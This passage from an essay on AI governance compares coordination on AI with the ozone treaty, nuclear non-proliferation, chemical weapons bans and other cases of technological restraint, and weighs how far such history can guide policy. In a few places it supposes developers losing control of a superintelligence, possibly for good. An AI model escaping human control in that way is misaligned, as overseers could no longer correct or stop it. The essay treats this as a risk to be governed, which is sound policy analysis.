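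Narrower systems could replace general ones for some purposes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. But a general system is worth more to its owner because it can do many people's jobs, so few developers have DuPont's reason to welcome a limit. A company that was ahead on safety might welcome a strict safety standard if it held back rivals. Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance "the green and the greedy", and think regulators should look for chances to form one.

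A developer that lost control of a superintelligence would suffer along with everyone else, so it has more reason for restraint than a coal company or He Jiankui had. This self-interest doesn't give it a reason to protect other people's wages.

People have so far seen only small AI accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A frightening event might push governments to act on AI, as the ozone hole pushed them to act before scientists had proved its cause. But the ozone layer could still recover after people had seen the damage, whereas people who lost control of a superintelligence might never regain it.

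AI may also leave less time to coordinate. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, and 23 between the bombing of Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, but governments did not ban their use until 1925 or the weapons themselves until 1993. It judges AI to be in a worse position than past arms control on most of the eight features it compares, though it calls its estimate of the time left for AI a conjecture.

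### How far history can guide a decision about AI

People may underestimate how often restraint succeeds. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people remember the weapons states built and forget those they abandoned. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States and the Soviet Union also abandoned radiological weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though many need more research.

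It is hard to tell why each project stopped. Teller's bomb may have been useless, since no army has a target large enough to need it. Maas also includes early electric cars, which he says lost to petrol cars because buyers thought petrol was more masculine, but weak batteries could explain the loss just as well. Dropping something useless doesn't show that a government could give up something valuable. Maas accepts that motives are hard to untangle, and that AI lacks some of the features that helped in the past. A project that earns nothing for decades is easier to cancel than one that already has paying customers.

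Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, answers part of this objection with examples of clearly valuable technologies that were restrained. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Safety fears have slowed nuclear power, and hardly any country has pursued the genetic modification of people, even without a treaty. Grace also doubts that coordination requires a world government to enforce a painful bargain. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it would do them no good, and developers would need no treaty either if they were equally sure that a superintelligence would kill them.

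They aren't sure, however, and some expect it to make them rich. Grace's medical examples also differ from AI because a country that delays a vaccine doesn't have to fear that a rival will use the vaccine as a weapon. The examples show that profit alone doesn't make a technology unstoppable, but they are much weaker evidence about a technology that two hostile states both think could decide a war.

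*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) contrasts the swift action on ozone with AI, where it sees "no consensus and even less willingness to act in a coordinated manner". That describes AI fairly well, but it would also have described CFCs in 1983, when estimates of the damage were falling and Europe still used CFCs in aerosol sprays. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys critics of the nuclear comparison, who point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and to the large part private companies play in AI. Both are good reasons not to copy the agency wholesale, but they don't rule out borrowing its inspections.

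Five cases are also too few to show which features matter most. The ozone treaty had nearly everything in its favour, so it can't show on its own whether trade penalties would have worked without cheap substitutes. The table also relies on hindsight. In 1975, most uses of CFCs would have been listed as having no good substitute. DuPont identified a replacement for its main CFC product in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, but had little reason to develop it until governments were ready to limit CFCs. The move to limit CFCs therefore helped produce the substitute, which later made limiting them easier.

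The world has also avoided nuclear war partly through luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Seventy-seven years have passed since a second country got the bomb. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of those years, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one. At 2% a year, the chance would have been 21%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore weak evidence of safety, like the space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster.
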